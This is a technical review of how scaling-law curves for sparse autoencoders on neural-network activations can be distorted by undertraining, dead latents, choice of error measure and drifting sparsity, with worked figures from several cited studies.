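Running out of data can hide the benefit of width. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained SAEs with 2,048 to 16,384 latents on GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather. The loss took at least 20 years of weather data, or about 1.2 billion activation vectors, to level off. Among their sparser SAEs, width had no measurable effect on the final error. They suggest that these SAEs may have been unable to revive dead latents during training.

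### The case for and against compute frontiers

Gao and colleagues call L(C) "arguably unprincipled" partly because people train an SAE to get its latents. This is a reason to train for longer than is compute-optimal, since a run can reach the best error for its budget while many of its latents are still changing.

The case for L(C) is that researchers have finite compute and must divide it between width and training length. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built their frontier to determine this split. They treated training loss as a helpful proxy for the usefulness of the latents, but cautioned that this relationship may break down at sufficient scale. An L(N) curve can't determine the split because it leaves out the compute needed to reach each point. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE illustrates the problem, and they say that in practice they would ideally choose a token budget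 between those of the two protocols.

Such a compromise may barely increase reconstruction error. In some of Anthropic's runs, halving the number of latents and training for twice as long, at about the same compute, changed the squared error and the sparsity penalty by less than 1 percent but reduced L0 by 30 percent. When the loss changes this little, a researcher can choose the longer run to improve the latents and give up almost no accuracy.

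An L(C) exponent is a poor description of the activations because it combines the benefit of width with the speed of training. Even for fully converged SAEs, if compute grows as n^1.65 and the reducible error falls as n^(−0.16), the error falls as compute to the power −0.10. Changing the optimiser can alter the frontier even when the subject model stays the same. Batch size and gradient clipping matter much more for L(C) than for L(N), presumably because they affect how quickly the error falls more than they affect the final error. A billion tokens provide about 244,000 updates in batches of 4,096 tokens, but only about 7,600 in batches of 131,072. A short run may need the extra updates, while a long run has enough at either batch size.

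Early-training effects might also explain why Gao and colleagues' smallest SAEs fell off the L(C) trend, though the paper gives no cause. For example, averaging the weights usually made the SAE worse during the first steps, so for L(C) Gao and colleagues recorded the lower of the errors with and without averaging. Researchers who fit L(C) should state which small runs they exclude and why, since dropping points at one end of the curve changes the exponent.

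### What counts as converged

Gao and colleagues trained to convergence "within some ε", and the form of this tolerance matters as much as its size. In the model above, three reasonable stopping rules give different results:

| Stopping rule | Growth in tokens with width | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Error within a fixed percentage of its limit | n^0.65 | Moves up, same slope |
| Error within a fixed amount of its limit | n^0.49 | Gains a false floor of that amount |
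| Improvement per million tokens below a fixed percentage | n^0.33 | Flattens as width grows |

The last rule is the easiest to apply, because it doesn't require an estimate of the final error. But a wide SAE improves more slowly, so the rule stops it further above its limit than a narrow one. If the narrowest SAE stops 1 percent above its limit, one 64 times as wide stops about 4 percent above. Measuring the improvement over the last half of each run avoids this problem, because the window then grows with the run.

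Learning-rate decay makes it harder to tell whether an SAE has converged. At a constant rate, as in Gao and colleagues' runs, the error levels off when further steps of that size no longer help, and a researcher can check this by continuing the run. When the rate decays to zero, as in Anthropic's recipe, the error levels off at the end of every run because the steps have become tiny, whether or not the SAE has finished learning. The researcher then needs a second run with a longer schedule to check for convergence. If a constant rate is too high, though, the SAE has converged only for that rate.

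### Reconstruction settles before the dictionary does

An SAE's reconstruction error can stop falling long before its latents settle. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, ICML 2026 workshop) compares pairs of SAEs trained from different random seeds by matching each decoder direction in one SAE to the most similar direction in the other, then averaging the cosine similarities. Two random dictionaries also score above zero, so Liu calculated the score expected by chance, which matched simulated baselines to within 0.03 percent.

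When autoencoders were trained on a small transformer that performs arithmetic modulo 113, reconstruction loss levelled off within 20 epochs (passes through the training data). By then, the dictionaries agreed with one another no better than random ones. For TopK SAEs, agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and approached 0.73, or 2.44 times the chance level. Liu validated this gap between when loss levels off and when agreement does on three language models, Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M.

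The Pythia-410M experiments also show how undertraining can distort a comparison across widths. Agreement had seemed to depend on whether the ratio of SAE width to the activations' effective rank (roughly the number of dimensions they use) passed a threshold. With enough training, SAEs at every ratio from 1.3 to 10 reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the chance level, and the threshold disappeared. Measuring too early can also overstate the final agreement. On the arithmetic model, reinitialising dead latents raised agreement to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it later fell below that of SAEs trained without this step.

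Ghosh and colleagues found a similar gap on Gemma-2-2B when they matched the latents of SAEs trained on less data to those of the 500-million-token SAE. The share of latents that met their strict matching criterion rose from 2 percent at 5 million tokens to 29 percent at 50 million, although reconstruction at 50 million was already close to that of the 500-million-token SAE.

Reconstruction error is insensitive to these differences because the latents that vary between runs contribute little to the reconstruction. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. They called a latent unstable if a close match appeared in at most 5 percent of the other runs, and stable if one appeared in at least 95 percent. Unstable latents fired on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for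 stable ones. Removing unstable latents barely changed the explained variance, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower firing rate.

More training may not remove all disagreement between runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents from different runs span similar regions of activation space, which suggests that several sets of directions can represent the same region about equally well. Liu's score of 0.73 after more than 1,000 epochs is also consistent with lasting differences. A scaling study that fits only reconstruction error can stop training once that error has converged, but a study that makes claims about which features appear at a given width needs to train at least a second seed at that width and check that agreement has stopped rising.

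## How do dead latents distort the width axis?

The width n on a scaling plot counts every latent in the SAE, including dead latents, which never fire. Dead latents don't contribute to the reconstruction, so an SAE with many of them performs like a narrower one. If the share of dead latents grows with width, the plotted error falls more slowly than it would if none were dead.

### How latents die

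A latent's weights change during training only in response to the gradient of the loss. When ReLU or TopK sets a latent to zero on an input, a small change to its encoder row or decoder column doesn't affect the reconstruction of that input, so the gradient for those weights is zero. A latent that is zero on every input therefore gets no gradient and stays dead unless changes to other parts of the SAE make it active again.

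A ReLU latent dies when its pre-activation, the encoder's output before the ReLU, is negative on every input. In a TopK SAE, even a latent with positive pre-activations is dead if at least k others have larger ones on every input. Training can kill latents. Anthropic found that most latents in its very wide early SAEs fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. In February 2024, it attributed this to the sparsity penalty suppressing them before they learned a useful direction.

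Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small and found up to 90 percent of the latents dead when they took no countermeasures. They reduced this mostly by initializing each latent's encoder row parallel to its decoder column and by adding AuxK, an auxiliary loss that gives dead latents a gradient. Among latents that have not fired for about 10 million tokens, AuxK selects those with the largest pre-activations (typically 512) and trains them to reconstruct the error that the live latents leave. This adds about 10 percent to the compute. With either change, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell, so a run that stops too soon ends with more of them. In the 16-million-latent SAE, 7 percent of the latents were dead.

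Anthropic tried a related method, ghost gradients, which helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in early experiments on larger ones. By January 2025, Anthropic was using a small penalty that gives a latent a gradient whenever it is inactive, and was initializing the encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents fired on each input, regardless of width.

### How death flattens the curve

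The three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet show how quickly the problem can grow. They called a latent dead if it did not fire over 10 million tokens.

| Width | Dead share | Alive count |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The widest SAE has 32 times as many latents as the narrowest, but only about 11 times as many live ones.

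Suppose the error scales as A·m^(−α), where m is the number of alive latents, and the alive share m/n falls as n^(−s), where n is the width. Then m grows as n^(1−s), and the error falls as n^(−α(1−s)). A researcher who plots error against width therefore measures an exponent of α(1−s) instead of α.

Anthropic's shares of alive latents give s = 0.30 between the first and second widths and again between the second and third, which would make the apparent exponent 30 percent too low. If the true α were 0.16, the apparent exponent would be 0.11, and halving the error would seem to require a dictionary nearly 500 times as wide instead of 76 times. This is only an illustration, because Templeton and colleagues fitted their scaling law to compute and to a loss that includes the sparsity penalty.

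A steady fall in the alive share leaves the log-log plot straight, so a good fit does not rule out this distortion. But the trend cannot extend to much narrower SAEs, because it reaches an alive share of 100 percent just below a million latents. A series that crossed that point would have a slope of α below it and 0.7α above it. A fit with a floor could easily match this bend.

Countermeasures can remove most of the bias. If 7 percent of latents are dead at a width of 16 million and none are dead at a width 128 times smaller, s is only 0.015. If 90 percent are dead at 2 million and none at 2,048, s is 0.33. Comparing a design with countermeasures to one without them could therefore produce a difference of a third in the exponent. Dead latents are unlikely to explain the steeper line that Gao and colleagues reported for TopK, because their ReLU baselines generally had as few dead latents as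 their TopK SAEs, or fewer.

Templeton and colleagues also found evidence that the alive count matters more than the width. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods) and checked whether each of three SAEs had a latent for each concept. In all three, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency in the training data was slightly below one divided by the alive count. For the widest SAE, this threshold is about one mention in 12 million tokens, while using its full width would give one in 34 million. After they rescaled the frequencies by the alive count, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent roughly overlapped. An SAE can reconstruct a concept without a dedicated latent by combining related ones, so the result supports the assumption about error only indirectly.

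### Activations that kill latents before training

The activations themselves can also kill latents. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same SAE settings on many networks. They found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72 percent on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins. They traced the difference to dimensions whose values are large and nearly constant across inputs. These dimensions make the mean activation μ long compared with the variation around it, which Simon and colleagues measure with the outlier ratio

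γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖

where σ is the vector of per-dimension standard deviations.

Before training, each encoder row w is a random direction of length one and the biases are zero. A latent's pre-activation on input x is then

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The term w·μ is a shift that is the same for every input, and only w·(x − μ) responds to the input. The shift has a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d across latents, where d is the activation dimension. The varying term has a typical standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√d. If it is roughly Gaussian, its largest value over N inputs is about C standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For 100,000 inputs, C is 4.26. No input can lift a latent above zero if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d, and the share of such latents is

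Φ(−C/γ)

The dimension d cancels out. Almost no latents start dead this way at γ = 1, but about 14 percent do at γ = 4. The share approaches one half as γ grows, because half of all random directions point away from the mean.

In a TopK SAE, a latent must also rank among the top k on at least one input. When γ is large, the k latents with the largest shifts win on almost every input. A latent must then exceed about t_k standard deviations of the shift, where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n), and the share that never does so is approximately

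Φ(t_k − C/γ)

This share depends on width, because t_k rises as k/n falls. With γ = 4 and k = 64, the formula gives:

| Width n | t_k | Dead at the start | Alive at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1.86 | 79% | about 440 |
| 8,192 | 2.42 | 91% | about 720 |
| 32,768 | 2.89 | 97% | about 1,120 |
| 131,072 | 3.30 | 99% | about 1,680 |

Making the dictionary 64 times as wide gives less than four times as many live latents at the start of training. Training revives some of the dead latents, but the wider SAEs have more of them to revive.

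The ReLU formula, by contrast, does not contain n. If the same share of latents is dead at every width, the whole curve moves up but its slope stays the same. Outliers alone therefore cannot explain why the share of dead latents in Anthropic's three ReLU SAEs rose from 2 to 65 percent, since all three were trained on the same layer.

Simon and colleagues compared γ with the share of latents that are dead at initialisation, using 454 combinations of model and layer from language, vision, protein and genome models. The rank correlation was 0.89 for latents that are dead because TopK never selects them and 0.82 for latents whose pre-activations are always negative. They rescaled every token to the same length before measuring γ, because differences in length can hide the outliers. The ReLU formula predicted too many dead latents in some layers of protein models, where activations have heavy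 tails and an occasional extreme input activates a latent that would stay dead if activations were Gaussian.

### Why training revives them slowly

Latents that lose the TopK competition recover fairly quickly. In synthetic runs at γ = 20, they revived within about 200,000 steps, because the winning latents lowered their activations after learning to reconstruct the mean. A latent whose pre-activation is always negative recovers only when the SAE's learned offset, b_pre, moves towards μ and cancels the shift. When Simon and colleagues froze the offset, these latents stayed dead for the whole run.

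The offset moves slowly when the mean is large. At γ of 5 or less, it covered about 99 percent of the distance to μ within 200,000 steps. At γ of 30 or more, it covered only 50 to 70 percent in 2 million steps, and 75 to 90 percent of latents were still dead. One reason is that the effect of a small change in an encoder weight is proportional to the size of the input, while the effect of a change in the offset is not. The live latents therefore learn to reproduce the mean first, which removes most of the error that would push the offset towards μ. With the other weights frozen, the offset covered 99 percent of the distance in about 120,000 steps, but in normal training it covered only 87 percent in a million.

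Recovery therefore depends on the length of the mean as well as on γ. One layer of the protein model ESM3 and one of AlphaFold3 both had γ near 15 and began with about 98 percent of latents dead, but AlphaFold3's mean vector was 160 times as long as ESM3's. After the same amount of training, 98 percent of latents were still dead for AlphaFold3, compared with 83 percent for ESM3.

Without AuxK, some live latents fall below zero and die as the winning latents lower their activations. AuxK keeps many of them above zero, which makes a large difference at γ between about 10 and 20. It does not speed up the offset, and it gives no gradient to latents with negative pre-activations because it applies ReLU first. At γ of 30 or more, most of the permanently negative latents were dead from the start, so AuxK has little effect on them.

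### What mean-centering changes

If the mean causes these deaths, subtracting it should prevent them. Simon and colleagues did this by setting the SAE's initial offset to the centre of the activations, which adds no computation when running the SAE. This reduced the share of latents that were dead at initialisation from 83 percent to near zero on ESM3 and from 98 percent to under 5 percent on AlphaFold3. On a middle layer of ESM3, training without centering left about 75 percent of latents dead, AuxK left about 25 percent, and centering left almost none.

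They also counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a matching latent in that layer, with 16 latents active per input.

| Width | Concepts without centering | Concepts with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

Centering raised the number of concepts found at every width, and the centred SAE with 2,048 latents found more than the uncentred one with 8,192. The number also grew faster with width. Quadrupling the width added 27 concepts with centering and 12 without, which corresponds to growth as n^0.17 and n^0.13. A researcher who used only uncentred SAEs would therefore underestimate the value of a wider dictionary. The evidence for faster growth is much weaker than the evidence for the higher count, because the growth rates differ only over the first doubling. Over the second, the count rose by 5 to 6 percent in both series.

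The choice of centre can affect the number of dead latents, because a few extreme tokens can pull the arithmetic mean away from the typical activation. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, centring on the mean raised the dead share at initialisation from 55 to 89 percent, while centring on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the activations, reduced it to zero. Gao and colleagues also started their offset at the geometric median, so extreme tokens should have had little effect on their joint law.

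Centering still leaves many latents dead when almost all the variance in the activations lies in a few directions. In the middle layer of Evo1, a model of genomes, 4 of 4,096 principal components contain 99 percent of the variance. TopK selects the latents aligned with those components, and 73 percent of latents were still dead at initialisation after centering. PCA whitening, which rescales the principal components to equal variance, eliminated these dead latents. It also changes what the SAE has to reconstruct, so reconstruction errors before and after whitening are not directly comparable.

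### Deaths during training

A centred start does not guarantee that latents stay alive, and a large mean can kill them during training. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, shifted GPT-2 activations along their mean to vary γ while keeping their overall size fixed. After training, 0.2 percent of latents were dead at the natural γ of 0.9, 84 percent at four times that value, and 99 percent at eight times. The ReLU formula predicts that only about a quarter would be dead at the start in the last case, and Norton confirmed that most deaths happened during training, largely within the first 50 steps. Centring still helped, cutting the dead share from 41 percent to 0.5 percent at a higher learning rate.

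These SAEs were trained briefly and without the usual countermeasures against dead latents. Keeping the overall size fixed also shrank the varying part of the activations, which made the sparsity penalty relatively stronger. When Norton adjusted the penalty to compensate, the share of dead latents still rose overall with γ, though not at every step.

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a different cause: many of the directions an SAE must learn are similar to one another. In their synthetic data, 98 percent of the latents in a TopK SAE with 16 active latents per input were dead when the true directions overlapped heavily, but only a small share were dead when the directions were independent. On a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 80 to 88 percent of latents were dead in TopK SAEs with 131,072 latents and no auxiliary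 loss. The synthetic test isolates the effect of similarity better than the Llama test, because a real model's activations also have outliers and rare features. The Llama SAEs trained on only about 400 million tokens, and Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge that some rare latents may have had too little data to activate.

### Can the alive count replace width?

One correction for dead latents is to plot error against the number of alive latents, m. If error follows A·m^(−α), the plot recovers α regardless of what share of latents are dead. The overlapping concept curves from Claude 3 Sonnet suggest that this can work within one family of SAEs. However, the alive count depends on how long the researcher watches for a latent to fire.

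A latent that fires on a fraction p of tokens stays silent over T tokens with a probability of about e^(−pT). If it fires once per million tokens, it has a 90 percent chance of looking dead over 100,000 tokens, the number of examples Simon and colleagues used for evaluation. Over the 400,000 tokens Norton used, the chance is 67 percent, and over 10 million it is almost zero. Simon and colleagues found that their dead shares levelled off by 100,000 examples, but their SAEs usually had only 8,192 latents, and wider SAEs contain latents that fire more rarely.

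Even a window of 10 million tokens may be too short for the widest SAEs. In Anthropic's 34-million-latent SAE, a concept with an even chance of having its own latent appears about once in 12 million tokens. A latent that fired only on those mentions would look dead 43 percent of the time, compared with less than 0.01 percent for the million-latent SAE. Real latents also fire on related text, so the true error is probably smaller, but it grows with width and inflates s. Correcting with the measured alive counts would then make α too large. A much longer window, however, counts latents like Anthropic's rare, uninterpretable ones as alive even if they contribute almost nothing.

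Another problem with using the alive count is that it results from training, whereas the researcher sets the width. A learning rate that is too high can kill some latents and leave the rest poorly trained. Plotting such an SAE at its alive count accounts for the dead latents but not for the poor training of the others. The correction can also hide the advantage of a design that keeps more latents alive at a given width. For planning, the full width n is the relevant number, because dead latents still use memory and compute.

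Across designs, the number of live latents does not determine the error. On Llama 3.1 8B, with roughly 32 latents active at a time, Chaudhry and colleagues' design had about 58,000 live latents and explained 20 percent of the variance, while the TopK SAE had about 16,000 and explained 51 percent. On ESM3, Simon and colleagues found that rescaling the activations reduced the share of dead latents to about 20 percent, but the SAE captured fewer concepts than one with no treatment.

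It is safer to prevent dead latents at every width and use the alive count as a check. If the slopes against n and m agree over several choices of window, dead latents are not distorting the exponent much. If they disagree, neither slope can be trusted on its own, and it is better to retrain the affected SAEs.

### Live latents can be redundant

The alive count can also overstate the size of a dictionary, because several live latents may represent the same feature. This happens in the model of Michaud and colleagues, described earlier, when many latents cover one curved surface. Feature frequencies in that model fall with rank i as i^(−(1+α)). If giving the i-th feature n_i latents reduces its error to n_i^(−β), the total error is lowest when n_i is proportional to i^(−(1+α)/(1+β)).

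If β is larger than α, the number of features represented grows in proportion to n, and the error falls as n^(−α). If β is smaller than α, the most common features take up a fixed share of the latents at any width. The error then falls as n^(−β), and the number of features represented grows only as n^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE ten times as wide represents about five times as many features. Every latent may still be alive, in which case plotting the error against the alive count instead of the width would not change the curve.

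Michaud and colleagues measured β at about 0.05 when they trained SAEs on points from the surfaces of six- to eight-dimensional spheres. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, as they expect of real features, the benefit of adding latents levelled off at about two latents per dimension. They consider this the strongest argument against widespread tiling. Their estimate that α is 0.5 to 0.7 is less helpful because it conflicts with their own model. They infer it from two Gemma Scope SAEs, where firing frequencies fall with rank as powers of −0.57 and −0.74. In the model, that power should equal −(1+α), which would make α negative.

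Direct evidence of tiling in language models is also weak. In some Gemma Scope SAEs, Michaud and colleagues found 10 to 100 latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. They examined these latents in one SAE of about 262,000 latents and found that every such neighbour was dead over more than 250 million tokens, so these pairs were not tiling a surface together. Chaudhry and colleagues report a maximum similarity of 1.000 in their TopK SAEs on Llama, but a maximum describes only the closest pair. It would be more useful to measure the share of live latents at each width that have a nearly identical live neighbour. If that share rose with width, the number of live latents would overstate how quickly the dictionary gains distinct features.

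## Which error should be plotted, and at what sparsity?

Mistuned learning rates, short runs and dead latents all change the SAEs themselves. The choice of error measure can change the curve even when the SAEs stay the same. Four measures are common. With E for the average over tokens, they are:

raw squared error = E‖x − x̂‖²

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − μ‖²

relative error per token = E[ ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖² ]

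training loss = E[ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ ]

Here μ is the mean activation and λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. Some code also divides the raw error by the activation dimension d, so two papers' "mean squared error" can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

### Dividing by a constant

Suppose the raw error follows A·n^(−α) + F, where F is the floor. Dividing every point by the same constant c gives

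(A/c)·n^(−α) + F/c

Dividing the error by a constant c divides the coefficient A and the floor F by c and leaves the exponent α unchanged. This also holds for least-squares fits to noisy data. Dividing the data, A and F by c divides every residual by c, so the same α gives the best fit. On log-log axes, the whole plot moves down by log c.

For SAEs trained on one activation site and tested on the same tokens, FVU is the raw error divided by a constant. Gao and colleagues compute this constant once, at the start of training. The choice between raw error and FVU therefore can't explain a disagreement about α within a single series.

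### When the denominator changes the result

The proof fails if c differs between points, as it does when a plot combines several layers or subject models. A February 2026 blog post, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, gives figures for the middle layers of two Pythia language models, using SAEs with 8 active latents:

| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error per token | 43.7 | 161.3 |
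| Variance per token | 226.7 | 4,131.1 |
| FVU | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The raw error is 3.7 times larger in the bigger model, but the FVU is five times smaller because the variance is 18 times larger. The post also argued that the better FVU hid greater damage to the model's predictions, but that claim did not hold up. The SAEs had trained on only 10 million tokens, and a follow-up, *Transport Geometry as a Testable Hypothesis?* (mongoobi, 2026), reports that the reversal was gone by 50 million. The variances are computed from the model's activations, so the SAEs' undertraining doesn't affect them.

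Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, give stronger evidence that a large denominator can hide errors. In the middle layers of many language models, a few extreme values put most of the variance along a single direction. If that direction holds a share w of the variance, the FVU splits into two parts:

FVU = w·FVU_dominant + (1 − w)·FVU_rest

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the total is about (1 − w)·FVU_rest. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but only 67 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

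Within one series, 1 − w is constant, so it does not change α if the first term is negligible at every width. But even a small error along the dominant direction can bias α. On GPT-2, w is 0.97 and FVU_rest is about 0.14, so the second term is only 0.0042. If a narrow SAE missed 0.1 percent of the variance along the dominant direction, its FVU would be 23 percent higher. If an SAE 64 times as wide had no such error, the effective exponent would be 0.05 too high. Delisle and Tan's SAEs were only four times as wide as the activation vectors, yet the dominant direction contributed less than 0.3 percent of their error, so the bias is probably small for well-trained TopK SAEs.

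Comparisons between training methods are less reliable. On Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening the activations lowered the error outside the dominant direction by 39 percent but raised the total error to 2.4 times its usual value, so whether whitening appears to help depends on which error is plotted.

The measured error also depends on which test tokens are used. For the public Qwen-Scope SAEs, the error outside the dominant direction was 92 to 220 times the total FVU at the early and middle layers tested. When Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8 percent of activations with extreme lengths, this ratio fell to about 1.03.

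Error measures also differ in the order of averaging. FVU divides one average by another, but some code computes a ratio for each token and then averages the ratios. *stefanhex's shortform* reported that the SAELens library and the benchmark suite *SAEBench* used the second method, and that mixing the two had produced nonsense results in an earlier comparison. Across a set of SAEs, the two measures were roughly proportional, but the ratio between them varied by layer.

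If the two measures were exactly proportional, they would give the same α, but they are not proportional if the error falls at different rates on different tokens. Suppose a tenth of the tokens lie ten times as far from the mean as the rest. The ratio of averages gives these tokens 92 percent of the weight, and the average of ratios gives them 10 percent. If their relative error falls as n^(−0.30) and the other tokens' falls as n^(−0.10), then at the width where both groups have the same relative error, the ratio of averages has a slope of 0.28 and the average of ratios has a slope of 0.12.

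Some measures also leave the mean activation in the denominator, dividing by E‖x‖² instead of E‖x − μ‖². Deviations from the mean average to zero, so

E‖x‖² = ‖μ‖² + E‖x − μ‖² = (1 + γ²)·‖σ‖²

where γ is the outlier ratio ‖μ‖/‖σ‖. The reported error is then FVU/(1 + γ²). At γ = 3 the divisor is 10, so an FVU of 0.30 becomes 0.03, and the SAE seems to explain 97 percent of the activations instead of 70 percent. A decoder that produced μ for every input, with no active latents at all, would score 0.10. At γ = 15, about the value Simon and colleagues measured on AlphaFold3, an FVU of 0.30 becomes 0.0013. The exponent at one site is still safe because γ doesn't depend on the SAE's width, but comparisons between sites are meaningless unless their values of γ are similar.

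Chaudhry and colleagues change the numerator instead, using the variance of the residual x − x̂, which leaves out any error that is the same for every input. If the reconstructions at every width are off by the same vector b, this removes the constant ‖b‖²/‖σ‖² from the ordinary FVU, which would otherwise appear as a floor in the fit.

Measures based on the subject model's predictions have the same weakness. Downstream loss is how much worse those predictions get when the model runs on the SAE's reconstructions. Replacing the activations with zeros does enormous damage to the predictions, and many researchers report the percentage of that damage the SAE avoids. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2 percent, yet GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

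### Why sparsity must match

An SAE can also lower its error by using more latents per input (a higher L0), so a curve isolates the effect of width only if L0 is the same at every point. TopK keeps L0 fixed, but under a sparsity penalty it can change with width. This applies to ReLU SAEs and to JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent stays off below a learned threshold.

Gao and colleagues' joint law gives a rough estimate of the effect of this drift. The table uses it to compare an SAE that has 4,096 latents and an L0 of 32 with one that has 262,144 latents.

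| L0 of the wider SAE | Effective exponent |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.065 |
| 32 | 0.094 |
| 64 | 0.123 |

If L0 halves or doubles over this range, the exponent changes by about 30 percent. The law describes TopK SAEs, and SAEs with an L1 penalty may be more sensitive. Anthropic published results for three penalties on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer, all with 131,072 latents:

| λ | L0 | Normalised squared error |
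|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 |

Between the first two rows, the error scales as L0^−0.6. The joint law gives an exponent of about −0.16 at the same width and k = 32. The subject models differ, and an L1 penalty also shrinks every latent's activation towards zero, so a larger λ raises the error by more than the loss of active latents alone would.

In Anthropic's example, described earlier, halving the number of latents and training for twice as long changed the error by less than 1 percent but changed L0 by 30 percent. At a fixed width, cutting L0 by 30 percent would raise the error by about 6 percent at the joint law's rate and 24 percent at the steeper rate. A plot of error alone would show the two runs as nearly equal and miss an improvement of that size.

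The training loss would be nearly tied too, because the L1 penalty also changed by less than 1 percent. A barely active latent adds as much to L0 as a strongly active one, but it adds almost nothing to L1. Anthropic also warns that losses with different penalty coefficients are not comparable, since changing λ changes an SAE's loss even if its weights stay the same.

Keeping λ fixed makes the losses comparable, but their slope combines the trends in the squared error and the sparsity penalty. If the penalty makes up half of the loss and falls as n^(−0.05) while the squared error falls as n^(−0.16), the loss locally falls as n^(−0.105), which matches neither trend.

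### Matching L0 under a penalty

To compare TopK with other designs at L0 = 128, Gao and colleagues had to estimate errors for SAEs that they had not trained. They trained the ReLU baselines on GPT-2 small with five L1 coefficients between 0.0017 and 0.017, which gave SAEs with different values of L0. They then interpolated with straight segments on a plot of log error against log L0. If neighbouring runs have sparsities L_a and L_b on either side of 128, with errors E_a and E_b, the estimate is

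log E(128) = log E_a + [log(128/L_a) / log(L_b/L_a)] · log(E_b/E_a)

This assumes that error is a power law in L0 between neighbouring runs, and that both runs are equally well tuned and trained.

Anthropic's table allows a check of the first assumption. Interpolating between L0 values of 8.7 and 81.6 predicts an error of 0.142 at an L0 of 33.2, which is 13 percent below the measured 0.163. For a smooth curve, the interpolation error shrinks with the square of the gap in log L0, so it would be roughly 2 percent if the runs' L0 values were 2.5-fold apart instead of ninefold. A 2 percent bias at only one end of a sixteenfold range of widths would change the exponent by less than 0.01.

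Interpolation also requires runs on both sides of the target L0 at every width. In Gao and colleagues' sweep, one version of the ProLU design never exceeded an L0 of 25, even with small penalties, so reaching 128 would have required extrapolation. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that L0 barely changed over a wide range of penalties in toy experiments with JumpReLU, so evenly spaced values of λ can leave large gaps in L0.

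*Aligned Training* (2026) sweeps four penalties for its ReLU SAEs at each of three widths and compares designs only at matched L0. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids interpolation with a controller that adjusts the penalty during training until the SAE reaches a target L0. This needs one run per point instead of several, but the penalty's path during training then differs between widths.

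### Lower error with worse latents

Even a well-measured curve at matched sparsity describes only reconstruction. There is some evidence that reconstruction is a useful guide to downstream loss within one design. When Gao and colleagues fixed L0 and varied only the width, squared error had a clean power-law relationship with downstream loss. But TopK SAEs had a lower downstream loss than the other designs at the same squared error and L0.

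At some sparsities, an SAE with worse latents can have a lower error than one with better latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated data from 50 known features, with 11 active on an average input. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. They then compared an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 to one they had built from the true features and also limited to 5 active latents. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct one had an error of 4.88.

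The trained SAE achieved this by mixing features that tend to occur together. If feature A often accompanies feature B and the SAE can't use a separate latent for each, adding a little of A to B's latent lowers the average error, but the latent no longer represents B alone. In a smaller test with five features, an SAE initialised at the correct solution drifted away from it when its L0 was 1.8 instead of the true value of 2.

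The evidence from language models is less direct, since nobody knows their true features. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how well a few latents could classify texts by known concepts. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200, well above the values of 32 or 128 used for many scaling curves. Part of the error reduction on those curves may therefore come from mixing. The toy experiments don't show whether mixing becomes more or less common as the dictionary grows.

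Even at the correct L0, reconstruction error may not show how many of the true features an SAE has recovered. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with a few common features and many rare ones. They trained SAEs of four designs, each with 3,200 latents and the correct L0 of 20. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three only 7 to 9 percent. The SAEs found the common features but missed nearly all the rare ones, which contribute little to the error and are the features that extra width is supposed to capture.

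Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts fixed at random values or held close to them. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These partly random SAEs explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for fully trained ones, and scored almost as well on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90). They conclude that good scores on standard metrics do not establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

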